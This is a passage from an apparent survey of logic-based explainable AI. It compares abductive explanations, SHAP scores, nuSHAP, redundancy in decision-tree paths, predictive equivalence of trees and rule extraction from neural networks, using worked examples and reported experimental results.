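| W only | reject |
| W, F and E | admit |
| F and E only | reject |

The applicant with W and G differs from the one with only W only in grades, so any explanation of the admission must include G. Nobody else in the records has good grades, so G = 1 is enough by itself. The only minimal explanation is therefore "good grades, so admit". By the same reasoning, the only minimal explanation for the applicant with F and E is "no work experience, so reject". A new applicant with good grades and no work experience matches both explanations, which give opposite decisions.

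Both explanations are also wrong about the classifier itself. It rejects an applicant who has only good grades (admission probability 0.0426) and admits one who lacks only work experience (0.6105).

Ordinary abductive explanations have all three properties, if "superfluous" is defined over the whole feature space. Two such explanations can never conflict, because an input that matched both would need two classes. A sample-based explainer has to give up at least one of the properties, for example by refusing to explain some decisions or by keeping superfluous features. If it kept every feature, it would report each applicant's full record, which never conflicts with another record but covers no other applicant.

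### Ranges instead of single values

An explanation such as "age 56 and height 180 cm" applies to very few people. An *inflated explanation* gives each feature a range of values that includes the original one, and the model predicts the same class for every combination within the ranges. A *most general explanation* covers as much of the feature space as possible. Marques-Silva reports that researchers have computed such explanations with MaxSAT solvers.

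The 2023 method for inflated explanations widens each range in small steps and uses a solver to check after each step that the class is still guaranteed. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* replaces these steps with an optimization. Its Onestep method uses the solver to find the nearest value at which the class could change, and ends the range just before that value.

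The result depends on the order in which the features' ranges are widened. In the network with two hidden units, the explanation for the input (1, 1, 0) is {1, 2}. Widening x1 first lets it fall to just above 0.5, but x2 then has to stay at 1. The paper's other method, Twostep, first widens each range only part of the way and then goes through the features again. With half-steps, it ends with x1 above 0.625 and x2 above 0.8125, which covers about 7% of all inputs. The class is certain throughout these ranges because the score stays above 0 even in the worst case, x3 = 1, where it equals 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 3.5. The space explanation x1 + x2 > 1.5 misses a small corner of these ranges but covers 12.5% of all inputs, because a higher value of one feature can make up for a lower value of the other.

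The paper reports that Twostep covers up to 72.6% more instances than Onestep. That figure comes from a neural network on one dataset of glass samples, where the average explanation covered 2.52 samples instead of 1.46. The gain was more useful on the banknote dataset, which has four features, where coverage rose from about 25 instances to 34. On the five datasets with 13 to 34 features, the network's explanations covered about one instance each with either method, usually only the instance being explained. Ranges help an explanation apply to other instances when there are few features, but they do little for long explanations because each additional range excludes more instances.

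### Guaranteeing confidence as well

For the applicant with all four features, the classifier gives a probability of 0.9971. All three abductive explanations guarantee admission, but the lowest probability they allow is very different:

- {W, G}: 0.9057
- {F, E, G}: 0.6105
- {W, F, E}: 0.5642

Chagas and colleagues let the user set a minimum score. If the applicant asks for at least 0.9, only {W, G} remains. Deletion works as before, except that the solver now looks for the lowest score possible when the free features vary, and the program keeps a feature fixed if freeing it would take this score below the minimum. Fixing more features never lowers the lowest possible score, so the result is always minimal.

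Tests of the method used boosted trees and four datasets. For emails in the positive class of a spam dataset, the model's average confidence was 0.92, but ordinary explanations guaranteed a confidence of only 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5. Requiring explanations to guarantee 75% of the original score, measured before its conversion to a probability, raised the guaranteed confidence to 0.89 and the average length from 13 to 19 of the 57 features. For between 1% and 34% of the decisions, depending on the dataset and class, the program found an explanation of the same length with a better guarantee.

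"Confidence" here means the model's own score, so a guarantee of 0.89 does not mean that the model is right 89% of the time. Measuring how often it is right requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

### Choosing among the guarantees

For decisions about people, constraints are probably the best way to shorten an explanation, because users can read and dispute them. A probability threshold depends on an assumed distribution, which is harder to inspect. Sample-based explanations make the most sense when nobody outside the company can examine the model.

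| Explanation | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic abductive | the class, for every matching input | the encoding is correct |
| With constraints | the class, for matching inputs that satisfy the constraints | the constraints also hold for new inputs |
| Probabilistic | the class, for a stated share of matching inputs | the distribution resembles real inputs |
| Sample-based | the class, for matching inputs in the records | the records are representative, if anyone applies it to new inputs |
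| Inflated | the class, for every input within the ranges | the encoding is correct |
| Confidence-preserving | the class and a minimum score, for every matching input | the encoding is correct, and the score is a good measure of certainty |

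## Logical relevance against feature-importance scores

All the explanations so far pick out a set of features. SHAP instead gives every feature a number, so users can rank them by importance. Since 2023, a group of logicians has argued that these numbers can contradict what logic proves about the same decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) first argued this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, using classifiers for which provably irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones.

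### From Shapley values to SHAP scores

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players of a game. A payoff function v gives a number for every set S of players. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

> φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before player i when the players arrive in random order. The second is what i adds by joining S. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average contribution over all orders. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, one of which gives zero to a player who never adds anything.

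The formula leaves the payoff open. As *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, each application has to define its own. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payoff is

> v(S) = the expected output of the model when the features in S keep their values and the others vary.

This expectation depends on how the other features vary. The critics usually assume that every point of the feature space is equally likely.

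### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Marques-Silva uses a regression tree, which outputs a number instead of a class, to illustrate the problem. Features x1 and x2 can be 0 or 1, and x3 can be 0, 1 or 2.

- If x1 = 1, the output is 1/2.
- If x1 = 0 and x3 is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, the output is 9/2 when x2 = 0 and 9/4 when x2 = 1.

For the input (1, 1, 2) the output is 1/2. Fixing x1 guarantees this output, and changing x1 always changes it. If any change of output counts as a change, {1} is the only abductive explanation, so feature 1 is relevant and the other two are irrelevant. (Marques-Silva allows a tolerance of 1/2, but an output of 0 would then count as unchanged. Fixing x3 = 2 would be enough on its own, which would make feature 3 relevant.)

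The average output over all 12 inputs is 13/16. It becomes 5/8 if only x2 is known, 1/4 if x3 is known but x1 is not, and 1/2 as soon as x1 is known. The table shows how much each feature shifts the expected output, in sixteenths, for each order of revealing the features:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
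| 2, 3, 1 | +4 | −3 | −6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | +4 | 0 | −9 |
| 3, 2, 1 | +4 | 0 | −9 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The SHAP scores are therefore 0, −1/16 and −1/4. The only relevant feature, x1, scores 0 because its contributions cancel. Revealing x1 = 1 early rules out the high outputs and lowers the expected output. If x3 = 2 has already ruled out the high outputs, revealing x1 = 1 rules out the output 0 and raises the expected output.

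### The argument and its weakest premise

The case against SHAP has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An importance score for a decision should be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones.
2. SHAP scores can break this rule in both directions, even when a program computes them exactly.
3. People use SHAP scores to judge which features mattered for a decision.
4. Therefore, SHAP scores can mislead people.

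The regression tree proves the second premise. The third is plausible, and early advocates encouraged that reading. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that any feature without influence would have a contribution of zero, and that any effect on the classifier's output would show up in the contributions.

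The argument depends mostly on its first premise. The premise is supported by the fact that an irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the decision or to change it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add that irrelevant features never occur in minimal adversarial examples, where distance is the number of changed features. This makes the premise more intuitive but is hardly independent support, since the features changed in such an example form a contrastive explanation. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as a failure to respect relevance. Under that definition, the conclusion is no longer about whether people draw wrong inferences, which only a study of users could show.

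One of the critics' examples does not need the first premise. A classifier with the same structure as the regression tree sorts inputs into four classes, numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. For the input (1, 1, 2), its SHAP scores are 0, 0.083 and −0.5. Renumbering classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 changes the scores to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, which moves feature 1 from last place to first by magnitude. Averaging class numbers is meaningless when the numbers are only names. Users can avoid this mistake by explaining the probability of one class, as they commonly do. But the regression tree shows that SHAP scores can still conflict with relevance when the output is a real quantity.

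### A contribution to the average output

A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures something other than logical relevance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes Shapley values as dividing up the difference between the prediction with all feature values known and the prediction with none known. In the regression tree, this difference is 1/2 − 13/16 = −5/16, which equals the sum of the three scores. Someone who knew nothing about the input and then learned that x3 = 2 should expect a much lower output.

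The admissions classifier shows why such information can be useful. Take the rejected applicant who has only work experience and a first application. Both are irrelevant to the rejection, whose only abductive explanation is {E, G}. If admission counts as 1, rejection as 0, and all 16 applicants are equally likely, the SHAP scores are:

- work experience: +0.16
- first application: +0.07
- failed exam: −0.26
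- poor grades: −0.34

It is sensible to tell this applicant that work experience counted in their favor but was not enough, and a score of zero would omit that. The first premise nevertheless implies that the two positive scores are errors.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two measures are different. They answer that irrelevant features should have no importance, which repeats the premise in dispute. The objection therefore justifies using SHAP scores to measure contributions to an average, but not to find out what a decision depends on. In the regression tree, SHAP ranks feature 3 first, yet changing x3 to any value would not affect the output.

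Another published defense of SHAP appeals to its results. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but cite its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues respond that popularity cannot establish rigor. Citation counts cannot, but a discovery that scientists later confirm by other means is evidence that SHAP helped them find something. Such evidence supports SHAP as a source of hypotheses, but a rejected loan applicant usually cannot check the explanation with a later experiment.

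### Constructed examples and the uniform distribution

The critics choose the numbers in their examples so that the scores cancel, and they assume a uniform distribution. The regression tree shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability that x3 = 1, and keep x1 and x2 evenly split and all features independent. The three scores are then

> 1/4 − 3p/4, −3p/16 and −3p/4.

Feature 1 scores zero only at p = 1/3, the uniform case. At p = 0.1 the scores are 0.175, −0.019 and −0.075, and feature 1 ranks first. But the irrelevant features still have non-zero scores whenever p is above 0, and feature 3 outranks feature 1 whenever p is above 1/6. A realistic distribution can therefore remove the most striking conflict, the zero score for feature 1, and leave the others.

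Huang and Marques-Silva answer the objection that such examples are artificial by giving families of them. In one family, a relevant feature scores zero whenever three outputs α, β and γ satisfy α = 3β/4 + γ/4. Infinitely many models satisfy this equation, but a small change to one output breaks the equality.

The cancellation also requires a feature value that sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the expected output. In a monotone classifier with independent binary features, a given value never does both. A relevant feature in the admissions classifier therefore cannot score zero, as long as every combination of values has nonzero probability.

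Another possible objection is that the examples jump between a few fixed outputs, while many real models are continuous. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with a function of two real-valued features that is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that its output never changes faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 is again the only relevant feature and has a score of zero, while feature 2 has a non-zero score. When x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 1, one version of the function equals

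> x1 + 7 · (x1 − 1) · (x2 − 1).

At x1 = 1 the second term disappears, so x2 has no effect. At x1 = 0.9, raising x2 from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Feature 2 is irrelevant only because x1 is exactly 1, and a user could reasonably want to know that the feature matters at nearby points. The example refutes the claim that continuity prevents the conflict, but also shows that relevance can be a fragile basis for judging importance.

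### How often the scores conflict with relevance

Marques-Silva reports counts for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables. Each function has 16 inputs, for a total of about a million decisions. The last column is an upper bound because one decision may account for several conflicts. "Outranks" refers to the absolute value of the score.

| Conflict | Functions with at least one case | Decisions affected, at most |
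| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The most common conflict is the least worrying, since it includes cases like the rejected applicant's work experience. The conflict in the second row is more serious, because many users use SHAP to rank features. This conflict affects most functions but at most a tenth of decisions.

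These rates come from the full set of 65,536 functions, most of which follow no pattern anyone would want to learn, so they are not rates for trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that exhaustive enumeration does not scale beyond a few features. Huang and Marques-Silva also examine publicly available decision trees, and Marques-Silva cites their results as evidence that the conflicts occur in practice.

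The SHAP tool usually approximates the scores, which raises a separate problem. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) cites experiments that suggest little to no correlation between the tool's results and the exact values. This criticism applies even if exact SHAP scores are a sound measure of feature importance.

### Paying for sufficiency instead of the average

The critics do not object to Shapley's formula. They keep it and replace the payoff:

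> v(S) = 1 if the features in S suffice for the decision, and 0 otherwise.

If we fix the features one at a time in random order, the decision becomes certain at some point. A feature's score is the share of orders in which fixing that feature makes the decision certain. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

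In the regression tree, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. For the applicant with all four features, work experience and good grades get 1/3 each, and the first application and passed exam get 1/6 each. For the rejected applicant, the failed exam and poor grades get 1/2 each, and work experience gets 0.

Létoffé and colleagues list three properties that the new payoff guarantees. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, renaming the classes does not change the scores, and the classes need not be numbers. But the new scores lose some information. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the decision. The payoff also credits a set of features only if it guarantees the decision for all inputs, so a set that does so for 99% of inputs gets the same payoff as the empty set.

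A compromise keeps the averages but changes the payoff to the probability that the decision stays the same. Marques-Silva reports that this removes the conflicts found in classifiers with more than two classes, but not those in Boolean classifiers.

### nuSHAP

Computing the new scores exactly would require a sufficiency check for every set of features. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a program that estimates the scores from random orders of the features, using a method from Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009). The experiments used enough orders to keep the error of an estimate within 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5%.

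Each order still needs several sufficiency checks, and a solver would be too slow to run them on a complex model, so nuSHAP checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs instead. The error bound therefore applies to the scores for that sample, and Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may not fully reflect the model.

They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 MNIST images, and gave both programs the same samples. They compared the rankings using *rank-biased overlap*, which is near 1 for similar rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. They included only the top five features and gave the highest places the most weight. The table compares nuSHAP's ranking with SHAP's ranking by absolute value, which is fairer because nuSHAP's scores are never negative.

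| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.69 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 |
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbors | 42 | 0.19 |
| spectf | nearest neighbors | 44 | 0.19 |
| spambase | nearest neighbors | 57 | 0.42 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 |
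| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 |

nuSHAP took 49 seconds per MNIST image, against 281 for SHAP. On the smallest datasets it was slower, at about 1.5 seconds against 0.1 or less.

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests. The experiment cannot show this, because it uses nuSHAP's ranking as the standard of comparison. A low overlap shows that the two programs rank features differently, as one would expect from programs that measure different things.

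The overlap measure also exaggerates small differences. Swapping the top two features and leaving the next three in place lowers it to about 0.47. Marques-Silva and colleagues are surprised that the overlap never reaches 1, but identical rankings score only 0.97 if the calculation stops at five places. This is the highest value they report, so some of the rankings probably agreed completely.

The MNIST result is especially hard to interpret. Neighboring pixels carry similar information, so two sound methods could easily choose a different top five from the 784 pixels. The sample contained only about 2,900 images, so a handful of pixels may be enough to separate one image from all those with a different class. nuSHAP would then treat those pixels as sufficient even if they are not sufficient for the network itself. A better test would use models small enough for a solver to establish relevance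 exactly, and measure how often each program ranks an irrelevant feature first. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype.

### Counting abductive explanations

Other researchers build scores directly from the list of abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) studies three such scores:

- The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature. Dividing by the total number of explanations gives a share.
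- The Deegan-Packel index gives each explanation one equal share of credit and divides that share equally among its features.
- The Responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

All three give zero to exactly the irrelevant features. For the applicant with all four features, whose explanations are {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, they compare with the Shapley-based scores as follows:

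| Score | W and G, each | F and E, each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, all applicants equally likely | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value with sufficiency as payoff | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Responsibility | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Holler-Packel, as a share | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Four of the five scores rank work experience and good grades above the other two features. Holler-Packel ties all four features because each occurs in two of the three explanations and the index does not account for explanation length. SHAP agrees with most of the logic-based scores here, so the two approaches do not always conflict.

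*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* rules out the Shapley value for combining explanations because the Shapley formula also needs payoffs for sets that are not minimal. This is a weak reason to reject the sufficiency-based version. A set of features suffices exactly when it contains an abductive explanation, so the full list of abductive explanations already determines every payoff. That list is hard to obtain in practice because it can be exponentially long. Sampling random feature orders avoids the need for the list but requires many sufficiency checks.

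## Whether decision trees explain themselves

Abductive explanations and SHAP scores are computed after a model has been trained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in high-stakes areas like criminal justice and healthcare, developers should build a model that people can read instead of explaining one that they can't. The standard example is a small decision tree. A reader follows the tests from the top down to a leaf, and the tests along that path serve as the reason for the decision.

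### The case for readable models

An explanation added afterwards can be wrong about the model, as the surrogate for the admissions classifier was for two of the 16 applicants. If the surrogate were right about all 16, the university could use it as the classifier and discard the original. A solver's proof avoids such errors if the model is encoded correctly, but it covers only one decision at a time, whereas an auditor can check the whole of a small tree.

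This policy would have a serious drawback if readable models made many more mistakes. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and her co-author doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. The evidence on trees supports a weaker claim. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-wrote, cites studies in which well-optimized single trees approach the accuracy of tree ensembles, which are often the best models for tabular data. It also cites work showing that simple trees are competitive with complicated ones when the outcomes in the data are noisy.

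This evidence shows accuracy close to the best but not equal to it, and none of it concerns images or text. Even on tabular data, a readable tree can be too small for the task. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that a tree of depth six, with 64 leaves to distinguish 26 printed letters, was only 58% accurate.

### A path with a superfluous condition

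The logical objection is that a path through a tree can be a poor explanation even when the tree is tiny. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant owns a home (x1 = 1) or has a guarantor (x2 = 1). A tree for "x1 or x2" that tests x1 first has three paths:

- x1 = 1: yes.
- x1 = 0 and x2 = 1: yes.
- x1 = 0 and x2 = 0: no.

An applicant with a guarantor but no home reaches the second leaf. The reason read from the path is "no home, and a guarantor", although the guarantor alone suffices. The path includes x1 = 0 only because the tree tests x1 first, but this makes it look as if owning no home helped.

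Testing x2 first only moves the superfluous condition to the reason for an applicant who owns a home and has no guarantor. Izza and colleagues prove that no order of tests avoids such a condition, however many features there are. For "x1 or x2 or … or xm", the answer is "yes" if the first feature tested is 1. If it is 0, the same problem remains with one feature fewer. Every correct tree therefore has a "yes" path with m tests, where the result of the last test is enough on its own.

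They also prove that a tree is free of redundancy exactly when each of its paths is a prime implicant for the class at its leaf. This condition is demanding because prime implicants often overlap, while a tree's paths never do, since each input follows only one. For example, "owns a home" and "has a guarantor" can both be true of the same person.

One function that meets the condition is (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z). A tree can test Z first, then X if Z is true or Y if Z is false, and no path contains an unnecessary test. But when all three features are true, {X, Y} is also a sufficient reason for the output, and no path contains both features.

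Rule lists have the same weakness, because a rule applies only after all the earlier ones have failed. In the toy dolphin classifier, a reason read off the list of rules would therefore include the animal's few teeth, which were irrelevant to the answer.

### How much redundancy real trees contain

Izza and colleagues looked for superfluous conditions in trees trained on public datasets. They used two learning programs, ITI and the newer Interpretable AI, which aims specifically at readable trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one superfluous feature. The averages hide large differences, as these Interpretable AI trees show:

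| Dataset | Paths in the tree | Redundant paths | Share of feature space they cover | Superfluous features per redundant path, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| car | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 25 | 80% | 75% | 33% |
| lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| adult (income) | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| compas (re-arrest) | 39 | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| pendigits (handwritten digits) | 61 | 0% | 0% | none |

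These trees are at most six levels deep, so a redundant path usually contains only one or two unnecessary features. The fourth column weights every combination of feature values equally, so the share of real cases affected could be higher or lower.

Some decision trees give needlessly long explanations on more than 80% of their paths, but the averages are below 50%. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, make the problem sound worse by writing that the figure is often above 80%. They illustrate the problem with the story of a bank manager, Mrs. Long, whose new "interpretable" AI gives loan applicants needlessly long reasons.

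Redundancy also occurs in trees from algorithms that optimize for both accuracy and sparsity, so it can't be explained only by the failure of the learning programs above to produce the smallest possible trees. In four such trees from published papers, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, which predicts re-arrest, has only five leaves. Three of its five paths are redundant, and a third of the features on each of those paths are superfluous.

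Textbook trees can have redundant paths too. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks and papers, each with at least one such path. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) analyzes a tree that sorts drawings into crosses and circles, taken from a textbook by Z.-H. Zhou. The tree has three leaves and the same shape as the tree for "x1 or x2".

The largest gaps occur in deep trees. On a thyroid dataset, one path has 40 tests, although five or six features are enough to guarantee the class. The dataset has only 21 features, so the path must test some of them repeatedly, and comparing tests with features exaggerates the redundancy. A tree with 48 levels would be hard to read even without redundant tests.

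Izza and colleagues worry that superfluous conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. This is plausible, but their experiments measure the length of paths, not how people use them. Even with superfluous conditions, a path is true of the input and guarantees the decision, which a surrogate's explanation may not do. Removing the superfluous conditions from a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds for Interpretable AI trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI trees.

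Marques-Silva nevertheless wrote in 2026 that proposals, including Rudin's, to use interpretable models instead of complex ones had been "largely discredited". This overstates the results, which refute the idea that a path is always a minimal explanation but also show that trees are unusually easy to explain exactly, which is a reason to use them. One of the four works he cites against the proposals is the paper by McTavish and colleagues, which Rudin co-wrote in defense of trees.

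### One function, many trees

McTavish and colleagues accept that a tree's paths can mislead. They attribute this to the way a tree combines a function from inputs to classes with a particular order for evaluating it. They call two trees *predictively equivalent* if they give the same class for every input. The two trees for "x1 or x2" are equivalent, and the function gives no reason to prefer either order.

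The order of the tests has practical consequences. If x1 is missing from an applicant's record and x2 = 1, the tree that tests x1 first can't reach an answer, even though the answer is "yes" whatever the value of x1. The order also affects *Gini importance*, a common score for how well a tree's splits on a feature separate the classes. McTavish and colleagues give an example of two equivalent trees for "x1 and x2", where one makes x1 twice as important as x2 and the other does the reverse. SHAP scores don't have this particular fault, since they depend only on the function the tree computes.

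To remove the order, McTavish and colleagues convert the tree into a formula:

1. They join the conditions on each "yes" path with "and", and join the paths with "or". For the loan tree this gives x1 ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2).
2. They look for pairs of brackets in which one contains a condition and the other its negation, and combine what is left. Here x1 and (¬x1 ∧ x2) yield x2.
3. They delete any bracket that contains all the conditions of another. The bracket (¬x1 ∧ x2) contains x2, so it goes, which leaves x1 ∨ x2.
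4. If several brackets overlap, they keep a smallest selection that still covers every "yes".

They do the same for the "no" paths. This is the Quine–McCluskey method, which engineers have used since the 1950s to simplify logical formulas. No bracketed term in the result has an unnecessary condition. Step 4 can discard valid reasons, however. For example, (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) leaves out X ∧ Y, which is also enough to make the formula true. McTavish and colleagues therefore also use the full list from before that step, which contains every prime implicant and is known as the *Blake canonical form*.

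They then counted how many trees were duplicates. For each of four datasets, they collected the *Rashomon set*, meaning every tree that had at most three levels of tests and performed nearly as well as the best one. The table gives averages over five splits of the data. The middle column leaves out trees whose last test leads to the same class on both sides.

| Dataset | All near-optimal trees | Without pointless last splits | Different functions |
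| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

At least about four-fifths of the trees in each set make the same predictions as another tree in the set. Any method that averages over the set therefore counts a function once for each tree that represents it.

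The formula also works better with missing data. When McTavish and colleagues deleted each feature value with 50% probability, the formula determined the class in 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did. In all of these cases, the class was the one the tree would have given with complete data.

### The dispute over efficiency

In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) argue that this method does far more computation than the problem requires. They construct a family of trees with 6r + 3 nodes and at least 2^r prime implicants, all of which the method has to generate. A standard implementation took 0.13 seconds on a tree with 21 nodes, 40 seconds on one with 33 and 46 minutes on one with 39. On a tree with 45 nodes, it had not finished after more than 41 hours.

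Their own test for equivalence compares paths directly. It pairs each path of the first tree with each path of the second that ends in a different class. If some input could follow both paths in a pair, the trees disagree about that input. If there is no such pair, the trees are equivalent. In the two trees for "x1 or x2", every "yes" path requires at least one variable to be 1 and the "no" path requires both to be 0, so no input could follow both. The test runs in polynomial time and took 3.7 seconds on trees with 1,203 nodes.

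Missing values are just as easy to handle, since the program only has to check whether the known values suffice for a class.

They also question whether the method is correct. A function can have several smallest formulas, so the method might produce different formulas for two equivalent trees and wrongly report that the trees differ. McTavish and colleagues rule this out by requiring sorted input and a program that always makes the same choices. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that nobody has formally proved that the software behaves this way. They show that the error is possible in principle but report no case of it. Comparing the complete lists of prime implicants would avoid the error, since each function has only one such list.

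The criticism is right about large trees, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev designed the slow examples to be slow. McTavish and colleagues work mainly with trees that have at most eight leaves, and they say their method is efficient because such trees are small. Their method also produces a short formula for the whole model, which the faster tests do not. This formula can always be written with no more brackets than the tree has leaves, even when the list of prime implicants behind it is extremely long.

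### Form or function

The two sides now nearly agree about single decisions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that equivalent trees have the same abductive explanations, so the reason an applicant receives need not depend on which test comes first. McTavish and colleagues also want explanations that don't depend on the order of the tests.

They still differ on what makes a model readable. Izza and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on interpretability meaning short explanations, and by that standard a tree fails whenever its paths are longer than necessary. McTavish and colleagues consider a model readable if a person can grasp all of its logic, and they offer the simplified formula as a better form of the same function.

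A model's readability depends on its form, while the function it computes determines which reasons are sufficient and minimal. A random forest with 100 trees could compute exactly "x1 or x2", but nobody could tell this by reading the forest. Rudin's argument requires only a form that people can check, so an extra condition on some paths barely weakens it. A bank could publish the small tree for auditors and still remove "no home" from the reason it gives the applicant.

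## Extracting rules from neural networks

Rudin advises building a readable model in the first place. Rule extraction instead starts from a trained neural network and produces rules or a tree to describe it. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s (*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, 2026), partly because networks often predicted better than rules and trees learned directly from the data.

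### Reading the weights or querying the network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the field's standard taxonomy. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists its five criteria: the language of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, the quality of the rules, the computing cost, and the range of architectures the method can handle. The second criterion gives three classes of method:

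- *Decompositional* methods read the weights. They find a rule for each hidden and output unit and chain these rules together.
- *Pedagogical* methods only query the network. They learn rules from its inputs and outputs.
- *Eclectic* methods look inside the network but return rules that lead straight from inputs to outputs.

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) points out that decompositional methods assume trained units take discrete values, such as on and off. Pedagogical methods don't need this assumption and work on any model that can be queried, but they don't show how the model computes its outputs.

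### A unit that counts

For example, a unit might have three yes-or-no inputs a, b and c, each with a weight of 4, and be active when the weighted sum exceeds 7. One yes gives a sum of 4 and two give 8, so the unit computes "at least 2 of {a, b, c}". Without counting, the same rule is written (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c).

Three brackets are manageable, but "at least 10 of 20" needs 184,756, one for every way of choosing 10 inputs from 20. Dropping any bracket would give the wrong answer when exactly its ten inputs are on.

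Early decompositional methods, which Towell and Shavlik (1993) call subset methods in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, searched each unit for individual sets of incoming links that guarantee its activation whatever values the other links carry. Abductive explanations use the same sufficiency test but apply it to the whole model. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional link, so every implementation limited the search. Even so, Towell and Shavlik's version produced more than 300 rules for each of two DNA problems.

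### M-of-N extraction

Their alternative, M-of-N, looks for counting rules directly. It takes six steps:

1. For each unit, group the incoming links that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete the groups that cannot affect whether the unit is active, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the units' thresholds.
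5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions.
6. Replace the weights with counts where this keeps the rules short.

In one of their examples, a unit has four light incoming links with an average weight of 1.1 and three heavy ones with an average weight of 6.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy links alone add up to 12.2. The light links never decide whether the threshold is reached, so step 3 deletes them and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

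Step 6 sometimes turns one rule into several. If a unit is active when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10, there are three ways to get there:

- at least two of B, C, D and E;
- at least one of B, C, D and E, and at least two of X, Y and Z;
- all of X, Y and Z.

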